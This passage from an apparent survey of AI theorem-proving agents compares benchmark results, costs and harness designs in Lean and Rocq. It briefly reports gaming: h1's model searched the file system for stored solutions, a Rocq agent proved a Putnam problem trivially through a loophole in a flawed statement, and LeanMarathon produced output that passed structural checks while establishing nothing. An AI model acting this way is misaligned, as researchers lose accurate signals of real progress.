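- **The training data covers the states the prover reaches.** A change to the prover can take it into states where the guarantee no longer applies.
- **States with similar representations have similar chances of success.** In Lean, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 6 differ by one character, but only the first has a proof. The scoring model has to represent them very differently.
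- **The labels record whether the best possible prover would succeed.** Nobody has such a prover. In practice, a run that fails on a true goal gives a misleading label, for the same reason that a failure message from AlphaProof is ambiguous.

The prover in the theorem also never backtracks, whereas AlphaProof Nexus can return to any sketch among its top 64. The bound does not apply directly to AlphaProof Nexus's ratings either, because they are relative and do not estimate a chance of success. Sonoda and colleagues leave it to future work to measure coverage, label noise and the gaps between good and bad steps in real provers, so their theory does not yet show how much any existing agent would improve with better scoring.

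## How many theorems do these agents prove, and at what cost?

By late 2026, the best agents could prove almost every competition problem in the standard Lean benchmarks, most graduate-level theorems, and a few per cent of the open problems that mathematicians consider important. A proof can cost from a few cents to more than a thousand dollars, and published averages often leave out failed attempts.

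### Competition problems

miniF2F no longer separates the best systems. The best version of Hilbert solved 99.2% of its test problems in 2025, and Moalla and colleagues left it out of their October 2026 tests of h1 because current models nearly saturate it. The table gives h1's best results on harder benchmarks, with one run per problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 | $9.17 per problem |
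| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | about $8 per problem |
| FATE-X | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 | $38 per problem |
| Formal Conjectures, solved problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 | a cap under $9 was enough for 66 |
| FormalQualBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 | $26.38 per solved problem |

PutnamBench went from hard to nearly solved in about a year. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems in 2025. The commercial system Aleph Prover had solved 500 of 660 by the end of November 2025 and 668 of 672 by 6 January 2026, at a reported $68 per solved problem. Simple agents also improved quickly. AxProverBase, from February 2026, solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems. h1, from October, solved 99 of the same 100, but it used a stronger model as well as a different harness.

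A few problems account for much of the cost. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 588 PutnamBench problems at an average budget of $5.28, 642 at $6.63 and 670 at $9.17. Moalla and colleagues then made eight more attempts at each of the two remaining problems. One problem had a faulty formal statement, and seven of the eight attempts succeeded after it was corrected. The other, from the 2021 competition, was proved in only one of eight attempts. They estimate that these two problems added about $5,800 to the roughly $6,200 already spent on the whole benchmark.

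In its faster configuration, h1 proved all six of the 2026 Olympiad problems in a combined 160 minutes, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single problem in 2024.

Most Putnam problems are years or decades old, so models may have seen their solutions in training. Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this helps. Recent competitions make such exposure less likely. GPT-5.2 predates the published solutions to the 2025 Putnam, and in h1 it proved all 12 problems for $565 in total. Claude Opus 4.5, which also predates them, proved seven for $1,429. Claude Opus 4.8 later proved all 12 for $7.87 each, but it came out in May 2026, after the solutions were public, so some of its advantage may come from having seen them. It also worked from a different set of formal statements.

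### Graduate-level theorems

On FATE-X, the hardest of the FATE algebra benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 solved 90 of 100 problems at an average of $38. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released about five months earlier, solved 81 at $113.

The price of a given score has fallen just as fast on the solved part of Formal Conjectures, a random sample of 100 research-level statements with known informal proofs. A Google DeepMind prover agent solved 66 of them with a cap of $100 per problem. h1 also solved 66, with a cap of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro and with less than $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's score of 50 with an estimated cap below 30 cents.

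Cheap models are often the better choice for easier theorems. On the 100-problem PutnamBench subset, Moalla and colleagues found that Leanstral 1.5, a small trained prover from Mistral, was the cheapest way to solve up to 72 problems. Reaching 99 required Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FormalQualBench remains difficult. In h1, Claude Opus 4.7 proved nine of the benchmark's 23 theorems, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 14. The count for Opus 4.8 is a lower bound, because Moalla and colleagues stopped that run after 17 hours. Eleven attempts with Opus 4.7 at one of the theorems, about groups, cost $6,000 and took 255 hours in total without producing a proof. The benchmark's usual cost figure excludes such spending because it averages only the successful attempts.

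### Theorems that need new definitions and lemmas

Competition problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already contains. For AutoformBench, published in November 2026, Arnal and colleagues chose theorems from advanced courses and textbooks. Mathlib lacks some of the theory needed to prove them, but has enough related material to make a proof feasible. Specialists wrote the formal statements, and the agent has to build the missing theory.

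The table gives each model's score with a cap of $200 per task. Its last column covers the 129 tasks that all nine models solved. For each task, Arnal and colleagues divided every model's cost by that of the cheapest model, then took each model's median ratio.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Cost relative to the cheapest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 4.8 |
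| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 9.7 |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are the two most attractive models, for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra solved 70 more tasks than any other model, and usually in the fewest turns. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed many more turns, but its tokens are so cheap that running it on all 341 tasks cost about $4,000, or $22 per solved task including the money spent on failures.

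Each task has between 1 and 59 gaps to fill, and an agent gets credit only if it fills all of them. The nine models averaged 66.4% success on the 230 tasks with one gap and 32.5% on the 111 tasks with more than one. GPT-6 Astra's success rate dropped less, from 90% to 66%, than the average for the other eight models, which dropped from 63% to 28%.

The multi-gap tasks have a median of five gaps. If each gap were as hard as a single-gap task and success on one gap were independent of success on the others, the average success rate would fall from 66.4% to about 13%. The real drop is smaller, probably because the gaps in a task share definitions and lemmas, and some are routine.

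Filling even a single gap usually requires a good deal of new theory. Of GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions to single-gap tasks, 90% used additional lemmas and 68% introduced new definitions. Across all 281 of its solutions, the median proof had 300 lines of code that contributed to the result, and the longest had 2,640. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of this code.

Success also varied by subject. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 tasks from a course on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 from a course on elliptic curves. The other models also had trouble with elliptic curves, so the low score seems to reflect the material more than a weakness of any one model.

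### Open problems

An open problem has no published solution for a model to reproduce, so solving one is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than proving a known theorem. But open problems range from obscure conjectures that nobody has seriously tried to prove, to famous ones that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, and success rates differ accordingly.

The easiest large collection comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences where contributors also record conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini choose about 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proving. In May 2026 they reported that AlphaProof Nexus had proved 44 of the resulting 492, all of which they checked for faulty formal statements.

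In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer models in a simple agent, with a cap of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a cap of $200. Adamczewski did not review the formal statements, so some of these results may concern misformalised conjectures. Most of the conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references, and one contributor proposed 37% of the whole set.

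Paul Erdős's problems are generally harder. AlphaProof Nexus ran on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and proved nine, or 2.5%. Two of the nine came from a question Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970 about infinite sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the system with mathematicians in other fields. It settled two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of them about 15 years old, and improved a known bound in convex optimisation by choosing the algorithm's step sizes while it searched for the proof.

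Proving a statement filed under an Erdős problem does not always solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and they regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Erdős problem 138 shows the difference. It concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. Agents have proved two statements about it:

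- AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap W(k+1) − W(k) grows without limit.
- h1 proved that W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit.

The main question is whether the k-th root of W(k) also grows without limit, which would mean that W(k) eventually overtakes 3ᵏ, 10ᵏ and every other exponential. Neither result settles this, because both would hold even if W(k) were k · 2ᵏ, whose k-th root approaches 2.

h1's proof was one of eight that it found, using GPT-5.6 Sol, among 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open. The others were a variant of Erdős problem 337, three OEIS conjectures, two conjectures about graphs and the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state of nine particles. The success rate was 3.4%, and Moalla and colleagues had to correct the statements of both graph conjectures before h1 proved them.

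Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to test only important problems. Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from 652 problems that were open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The older OpenAI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

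With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more problems, including Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of positive integers can be if every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

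Two of the five conjectures now look fairly easy for this model, which settled problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. But it completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures without settling any, so a few more attempts of the same kind would probably not help much with those.

These rates describe agents with modest budgets and no human guidance. Much larger efforts have solved more famous problems. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's point that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so such announcements don't provide a success rate.

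### Counting the cost of failure

A researcher who wants a theorem proved has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Across the nine models in AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues spent $125,606 on 3,069 runs, of which 1,700 succeeded. Successful runs cost $28 on average, but the total cost per success, including failed runs, was $74. Failed runs averaged $57, well below the $200 cap, partly because a model could report failure after using 10% of its budget.

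The gap between the cost of a successful attempt and the total cost per success widens as success becomes rarer. In *OEIS Open*, each conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost an average of $10. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the total was about $127 per settled conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues give a cost of a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem that AlphaProof Nexus solved, but they say this excludes the considerable expense of finding out which problems were tractable. They don't report that expense. If the average search had cost $300, the total would be almost $12,000 per solved problem. This is close to the roughly $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom estimate from GPT-6 Astra's two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each. Including their additional attempts, they spent over $220,000 to settle five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

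The cap also affects which proofs count. Adamczewski and Bloom's program calculated GPT-6 Astra's costs using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. They recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded a disproof of Erdős problem 1 that had cost $405. With a cap of $500, the model would have scored three out of 68.

For this reason, plotting success against spending is more useful than reporting a single score. In *OEIS Open*, the share of conjectures settled rose by roughly ten percentage points each time the budget per conjecture increased tenfold. If that trend continued, raising Claude Fable 5's share from 44% to 64% would require a cap of about $20,000 per conjecture. Adamczewski saw no clear plateau up to $200, but nobody has tested the trend near $20,000.

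A larger budget can fund one long attempt or several shorter ones, and the better choice depends on how much the attempts vary. In a hypothetical example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts that both stop at the first proof succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because if one attempt would be expensive, the other usually finds a quick proof and ends both.

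On five Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found the opposite at moderate budgets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at even higher cost. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all five problems, so the success rate on a randomly chosen open problem would be far lower.

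### Which problems the benchmarks include

These benchmarks include only problems that can be stated in Lean, which favours subjects that Mathlib covers well. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is mature and problems often split into manageable parts. Success rates in these fields may not carry over to areas whose basic objects Mathlib does not yet define.

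Lean can also make a benchmark problem harder. If a model finds a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, it has to prove that theorem too, which may take more work than the new argument. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability. They gave the agents an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but the same collection had made no difference to the number of conjectures settled in *OEIS Open*.

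Open problems also lose their main advantage once someone solves them, because the solutions can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind both *OEIS Open* and *FrontierMath Erdős*, plans to remove problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. If a new model fails on a problem that an older one solved, the result is still informative, since exposure to the solution could only have helped the new model.

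## Do elaborate agents or trained provers beat a simple loop?

One argument for elaborate agents is that Lean can check a proof sketch before its lemmas have proofs, so a program can split a theorem, give the lemmas to separate agents and keep every piece that passes. An argument for trained provers is that Lean's checks provide a reliable, easily obtained training signal. *Seed-Prover 1.5* also points out that a hard theorem can take thousands of lines of Lean, which is too much for a model to write in one pass.

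The opposing view is that a capable model can do its own planning if it has good feedback and enough computation. Moalla and colleagues call this a bitter lesson, after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that scale with computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Moalla and colleagues also complain that new workflows usually arrive with a stronger model or a larger budget, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gain. The most useful comparisons use the same model and account for cost.

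### Four agents on nine Erdős problems

After AlphaProof Nexus solved its nine Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four versions of it on the same nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the proofs in all four versions.

- The basic agent runs separate refinement loops that share nothing.
- The second version can also send open goals to AlphaProof.
- The third has the shared pool of ranked sketches but not AlphaProof.
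- The full agent has both.

The basic agent solved all nine problems, which surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. When they planned the project, simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems, so they used the full agent for the large run.

The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic loop on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the rest. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made little difference to the cost on four of the six problems in the main comparison and saved money on the other two. These costs leave out AlphaProof's own computation, about $60 per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues say including it would not change the outcome beyond the margin of error. The strength of the language model mattered more than any of these additions. The basic loop solved none of the problems with the smaller models Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,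 and AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

Each attempt by the full agent uses ten prover subagents, so it is natural to compare it with ten attempts by the basic agent. Based on the success rates that Moalla and colleagues collected, ten basic attempts included at least one success about 96% of the time on five of the six problems, while one attempt by the full agent succeeded 76% of the time. On problem 125, the full agent did better, succeeding 50% of the time compared with 10% for ten basic attempts.

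The basic agent's perfect score is more impressive because all nine problems were ones the full agent had already solved. The test therefore left out any problem that only the basic agent could solve. Suppose two equally good agents each solve nine of the 353 problems, with five in common. On the first agent's nine problems, the first would score 9 and the second 5.

But the same choice removed the problems that were too hard for the full agent, where a better design might matter most. The test also doesn't show that the basic agent would have found the nine among the 353 as cheaply, because it had 100 attempts at each problem and was given only statements that this kind of system was known to be able to prove.

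### The same model in different harnesses

h1 and Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a graph of lemmas, both have results on PutnamBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the average cost per problem at three levels of success. The last row uses stronger models.

| Problems solved, of 672 | Goedel-Architect | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | $0.44 | $0.46 |
| 597 and 598 | $1.47 | $1.08 |
| 642 | $5.80 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) | $6.32 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

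In the middle row, h1 and Goedel-Architect effectively tied, with 598 and 597 problems solved. h1 made one attempt at each problem, while Goedel-Architect's total counts problems solved in at least one of four runs that started from informal proofs. Moalla and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 Pro for those runs, so the models may not match exactly.

The difference in cost is uncertain too. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own machines and estimated what a provider would have charged after savings from caching. Chung and colleagues don't state the prices or cache use behind their figure. At 508 problems the costs are nearly the same, and at 642 Goedel-Architect is slightly cheaper.

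The blueprint does have an advantage over a weaker loop. Without the notes it writes between rounds, h1 needed $0.78 per problem to solve 508 problems, compared with Goedel-Architect's $0.44. Chung and colleagues' own baseline, which was weaker still, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash access to Lean without a blueprint. It solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 attempts at each problem. With the same model, h1 solved 89.0% of the full benchmark in one attempt, so most of the blueprint's large apparent benefit came from comparing it with such a weak baseline.

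Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on the six Erdős problems from the AlphaProof Nexus comparison, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 16 attempts at each. The table's cost column excludes Problem 125.

| System | Success on five problems | Cost of a successful search | Success on problem 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 0% |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 | about 3% |
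| Full AlphaProof Nexus, one attempt | 76% | $317 | 50% |

On the five problems, h1 did better than both versions of AlphaProof Nexus and cost less. The costs cover only searches that found a proof, because Tsoukalas and colleagues don't report the cost of failed ones. Moalla and colleagues had also adjusted h1's prompt after seeing its model search the file system for stored solutions, so h1 had some tuning on these problems.

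On Problem 125, by contrast, all 16 h1 attempts ended when Lean ran out of time in a way the harness couldn't recover from. Moalla and colleagues blame their interface to Lean, so it's unclear whether the model would have found the proof without this problem. Across all six problems, the full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 71.7% of the time with one attempt, and h1 succeeded 68.8% of the time. With three attempts, h1's success rate was 79.7%.

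### When the models differ too

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the coding agent Claude Code a set of Lean tools and two ways to consult other models. One is an informal prover, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in ordinary language and can revise it up to 20 times until it passes three separate checks, also by Gemini 3 Pro. The other lets the agent discuss an obstacle with another model.

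They tested the system on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model. It solved four problems without the informal prover and 11 with it, missing only A5, which asks which patterns of rises and falls fit the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, two orderings rise and then fall (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1), but only one rises twice (1, 2, 3). The key lemma is that alternating patterns fit the most orderings.

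Claude repeatedly got stuck on this lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the conversation had become too long, so they gave the lemma to a subagent. The subagent repeatedly got a hint from GPT-5.2 and tried to formalise it, until it succeeded. They allowed about $1,000 for A5, compared with $50 for most problems, and the proof took 34 hours.

h1's $565 run with GPT-5.2, which also proved all 12 problems, used the same formal statements and no special workflow. A5 accounted for $81.52 of the cost. Numina-Lean-Agent's budgets added up to $1,800, though its actual spending may have been lower. It was also faster, taking about 65 hours in total to h1's 161.

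This result shows that A5 didn't require subagents, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.5 could have solved it without help. With Opus 4.5 alone, h1 solved seven problems, while Numina-Lean-Agent solved four without its informal prover and 11 with it. The informal prover adds a second model, Gemini, so the improvement may come more from Gemini's mathematical ability than from how the system combines the models.

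On PutnamBench, AxProverBase proved 54.7% of the problems using at most 4.2 million tokens per problem and 1.4 million on average. Hilbert proved 55.9% using at most 1,880 million tokens per problem. When Requena and colleagues compared the two at a limit of one million tokens per problem, AxProverBase proved about 40% and Hilbert about 15%.

A simple loop such as AxProverBase can match an elaborate system such as Hilbert with a small fraction of the tokens. But AxProverBase used Claude Opus 4.5, while Hilbert used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with a trained prover, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result is due to the simpler design and how much to the better model. Hilbert also reached 70% with many more attempts, and Requena and colleagues didn't test AxProverBase with that many.

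### What special training adds

OProver was trained for the task it performs in use, repairing failed proofs. Training began with 65 billion tokens of mathematics, code and Lean. Then, over several cycles, the model tried to prove theorems, with similar verified proofs to consult and Lean's errors after every failure. Each successful repair became a training example containing the theorem, the retrieved proofs, the failed attempt, the errors and the corrected proof. Reinforcement learning followed on theorems the model could prove only some of the time, with a reward only for proofs that Lean accepted. The new proofs also went into the collection the model searches.

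The 8-billion-parameter version proved 79.5% of the miniF2F test problems before these cycles and 91.8% after three of them. The next table gives results from *OProver* at pass@32. The first four models are trained provers and the last is a general-purpose model.

| Model | Parameters | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OProver-32B | 32 billion | 93.3% | 11.3% |
| OProver-8B | 8 billion | 91.8% | 9.0% |
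| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 85.8% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 77.9% | 5.8% |

OProver-8B, the smaller OProver model, outscored a trained prover more than 80 times its size. Some of this advantage comes from the test conditions, because each OProver attempt included several rounds of repair, while the other models in the table wrote each proof once. Limited to one round, OProver-8B still proved 87.7% of miniF2F and 5.7% of PutnamBench, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2, which is four times its size.

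OProver-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it can run on a single graphics card. A laboratory can keep using the same version of a small open model like this for years and doesn't have to send unpublished work to a provider. Such a model is a sensible first choice for the many easy lemmas in a large project, as the small trained prover Leanstral 1.5 was for the easier PutnamBench problems.

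On hard problems, the trained models fall behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose open model, running in h1. On PutnamBench, OProver-32B solved 11.3% of the problems, or about 76, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598. More computation closes little of this gap, since raising OProver-32B's budget from 8 proofs per problem to 256 only raised its score from 6.4% to 11.3%. On FATE-X, Leanstral 1.5 solved 34 of 100 problems, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43.

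Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, is the strongest evidence for special training, and it also has an elaborate workflow. Its trained prover submits one lemma at a time to Lean, keeps the lemmas that pass, and can search Mathlib or run Python code between submissions. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

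In the full workflow, one model writes an informal proof and a second model, also specially trained, turns it into a sketch with at least three lemmas. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and the system splits any that remain open. The table compares this workflow with the prover alone and with AxProverBase, which used a general-purpose model from about the same time.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
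|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 54% | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full workflow | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 66% | 24% |

At the end of 2025, a trained prover in an elaborate workflow was well ahead of this simple loop. The workflow could use the equivalent of ten days on one H20 graphics chip for each problem, far more than the prover had on its own, and it also had help from the informal prover. The gain from 54% to 88% therefore reflects more computation and an extra model as well as the splitting into lemmas.

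Training can also make up for a simpler design. Seed-Prover 1.5's prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, while the previous version had solved 331 with a multi-step workflow.

Seed-Prover 1.5 soon lost its lead. By October 2026, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems. A simple loop can use a new general-purpose model as soon as it comes out, whereas the developers of a trained prover have to repeat at least part of the training.

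### Simple loops are not all alike

The performance gaps between simple loops are often larger than those between h1 and the elaborate systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while AxProverBase solved 18. Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both.

| Harness | PutnamBench, 100 problems | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its own tools | 81 | 63 |
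| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 95 | 73 |
| h1 | 99 | 83 |

Unmodified Claude Code's main problem was stopping too early. In 30 cases, it ended a run normally without a valid proof of a problem that h1 solved. The validator rejected its final file in 28 of these cases. With h1's tools, which include the validator, Claude Code solved 20 of the 30.

Humanfia, another simple loop, starts a new session of its coding agent in every round and carries over only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. With GPT-5.5 it solved 670 PutnamBench problems at a reported $44.60 each, while h1 solved the same number with the same model for $9.17 each. A new workflow could therefore cost four times as much as h1 and still look efficient in a paper that compared it only with Humanfia.

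Published baselines can mislead in the same way. OpenGauss, a set of instructions from the company Math Inc., has Claude Code plan, prove, review and replan. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a limit of four hours per theorem, it proved eight of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, while plain Claude Code proved four in Math Inc.'s run. Moalla and colleagues repeated the plain run with a setting in which a small model judges whether the task is complete, and Claude Code proved seven. Four runs of h1 proved seven, six, eight and six. OpenGauss may still be slightly better than an average h1 run, but it is not twice as good as a simple loop.

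h1 is also only relatively simple. It has more than a dozen tools, long prompts based partly on failures seen in earlier runs, and detailed rules for recovering when Lean crashes. Its prompt includes advice to break hard proofs into lemmas and test the outline with placeholders. Goedel-Architect's program requires a blueprint for every theorem, while h1 lets the model decide whether to split a theorem and when to abandon the plan. Both sides use lemmas, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the program or the model should make these decisions.

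### Where structure still helps

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with elaborate systems on 707 problems and found two that an elaborate system solved but h1 could not with the same model. One is Erdős problem 125. The other is a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups, from FormalQualBench. MerLean, a system that splits theorems recursively, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7 in just over three hours, using a plan with 32 parts. h1's 11 attempts at it with the same model all failed and cost $6,000 in total.

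MerLean proved ten of the FormalQualBench theorems with Opus 4.7 and h1 proved nine. MerLean's successful proofs cost $118 on average, and h1's cost $44. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also proved Burnside's theorem. This fits the prediction that better models will make workflows like MerLean's unnecessary, but Moalla and colleagues did not run MerLean with the newer model, so we don't know whether it would have improved too.

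These exceptions are too few to show which kinds of theorem a more structured agent helps with. They also come mostly from single runs, and the figure of two depends on how many times Moalla and colleagues retried. For example, on another set of formal statements of the 2025 Putnam problems, MerLean proved all 12 with Opus 4.7, while h1 proved 11 and needed up to six more attempts at the last one.

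An elaborate system can also be worth its cost if it saves time. h1 works through a proof in sequence, whereas a system with a list of separate lemmas can have many agents work on them at once. A mathematician who needs a result the same day may prefer to pay more for the parallel search.

The argument for planning is stronger for projects that don't fit in one file. Liu and colleagues used Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of bounds on integrals. When Claude Code tried to prove the main theorem directly, it often chose awkward formulations and got stuck, so the team had it work from a blueprint, which the agent and two human experts revised as problems appeared. In less than two weeks of intermittent work, they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. But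 the team didn't try the same project with a persistent loop like h1, so it's unclear how much the blueprint contributed.

A plan doesn't guarantee progress on this scale. *Lea* (2026) describes a run of LeanMarathon, the system for translating research papers into Lean, on a paper that needed theory missing from Mathlib. The agents produced a project that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

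## Do the methods work in Rocq and Isabelle, and on software?

Most results so far come from Lean and problems that need few definitions beyond Mathlib's. Rocq and Isabelle have their own tactics and libraries, so a model that writes good Lean may still write invalid Rocq. Both provers have long been used for software verification, where a proof may depend on hundreds of definitions and lemmas that exist in only one project.

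Training data is scarce in all of these languages. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest public repositories contain about 300 million tokens each of Rocq and Lean, compared with more than 100 billion tokens of open-source Python. Lean's advantage comes more from what people have built for it than from the amount of data. Most trained provers work in Lean, and many published solutions to benchmark problems are written in it.

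Rocq and Isabelle have strong automation in CoqHammer and its Isabelle counterpart, Sledgehammer. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoqHammer proved 55 of 200 CoqStoq theorems without any language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sledgehammer proved 40.3% of a set of theorems about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. An agent can use these tools for the goals they can prove and its language model for the rest.

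### The 2025 Putnam in Rocq

*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a general-purpose model's mathematical ability carries over to Rocq, which has had less attention than Lean. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code without internet access, worked on Rocq versions of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. The Lean solutions were published after the model's training data ended.

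The agent solved 10 of the 12 problems with 5,542 lines of Rocq. It launched 141 subagents and made 12,427 tool calls over 17.7 hours of computing, spread across about two days. The run used 1.9 billion tokens, 95% of them read from a cache, and cost an estimated $1,760. *Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq* (Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues, 2026) still includes an older estimate of $5,279, which used prices about three times as high for the same tokens.

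As in Lean, most of the budget went to a few problems. The four easiest took about 100 million tokens in total, while the two unsolved ones, A5 and B6, took about 800 million. Many subagents tried much the same approach to the same obstacle, and the agent had no rule for giving up.

The result compares well with results in Lean. h1 solved seven of these problems with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5, and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 with Opus 4.5 and help from models from two other companies. The models and harnesses differ too much to measure the effect of the language, but Opus 4.6 can clearly solve hard problems in Rocq. The agent later solved B6 when it could read the Lean proof. Work on A5, which was also the hardest problem for Numina-Lean-Agent, grew into a new combinatorics library of about 17,600 lines.

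One of the ten solutions, to problem A3, at first relied on a flaw in the Rocq statement. The problem is about a game in which two players take turns and a player with no legal move loses. The statement defined a strategy as a function that returns either a move or nothing, so a strategy of never moving was compatible with any game. The agent used this to give a trivial proof that Bob, one of the players, wins.

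The agent's first proof was valid, but the statement was a misformalisation with a loophole. When Baudart and colleagues asked the agent to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a stronger statement before concluding that the statement's description of the game was flawed. They then pointed it to another team's Lean version, in which the player has to produce a valid move. The agent translated that version into Rocq and proved it in about an hour. Without this help, its score would have been nine.

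### Compiling whole files or running single tactics

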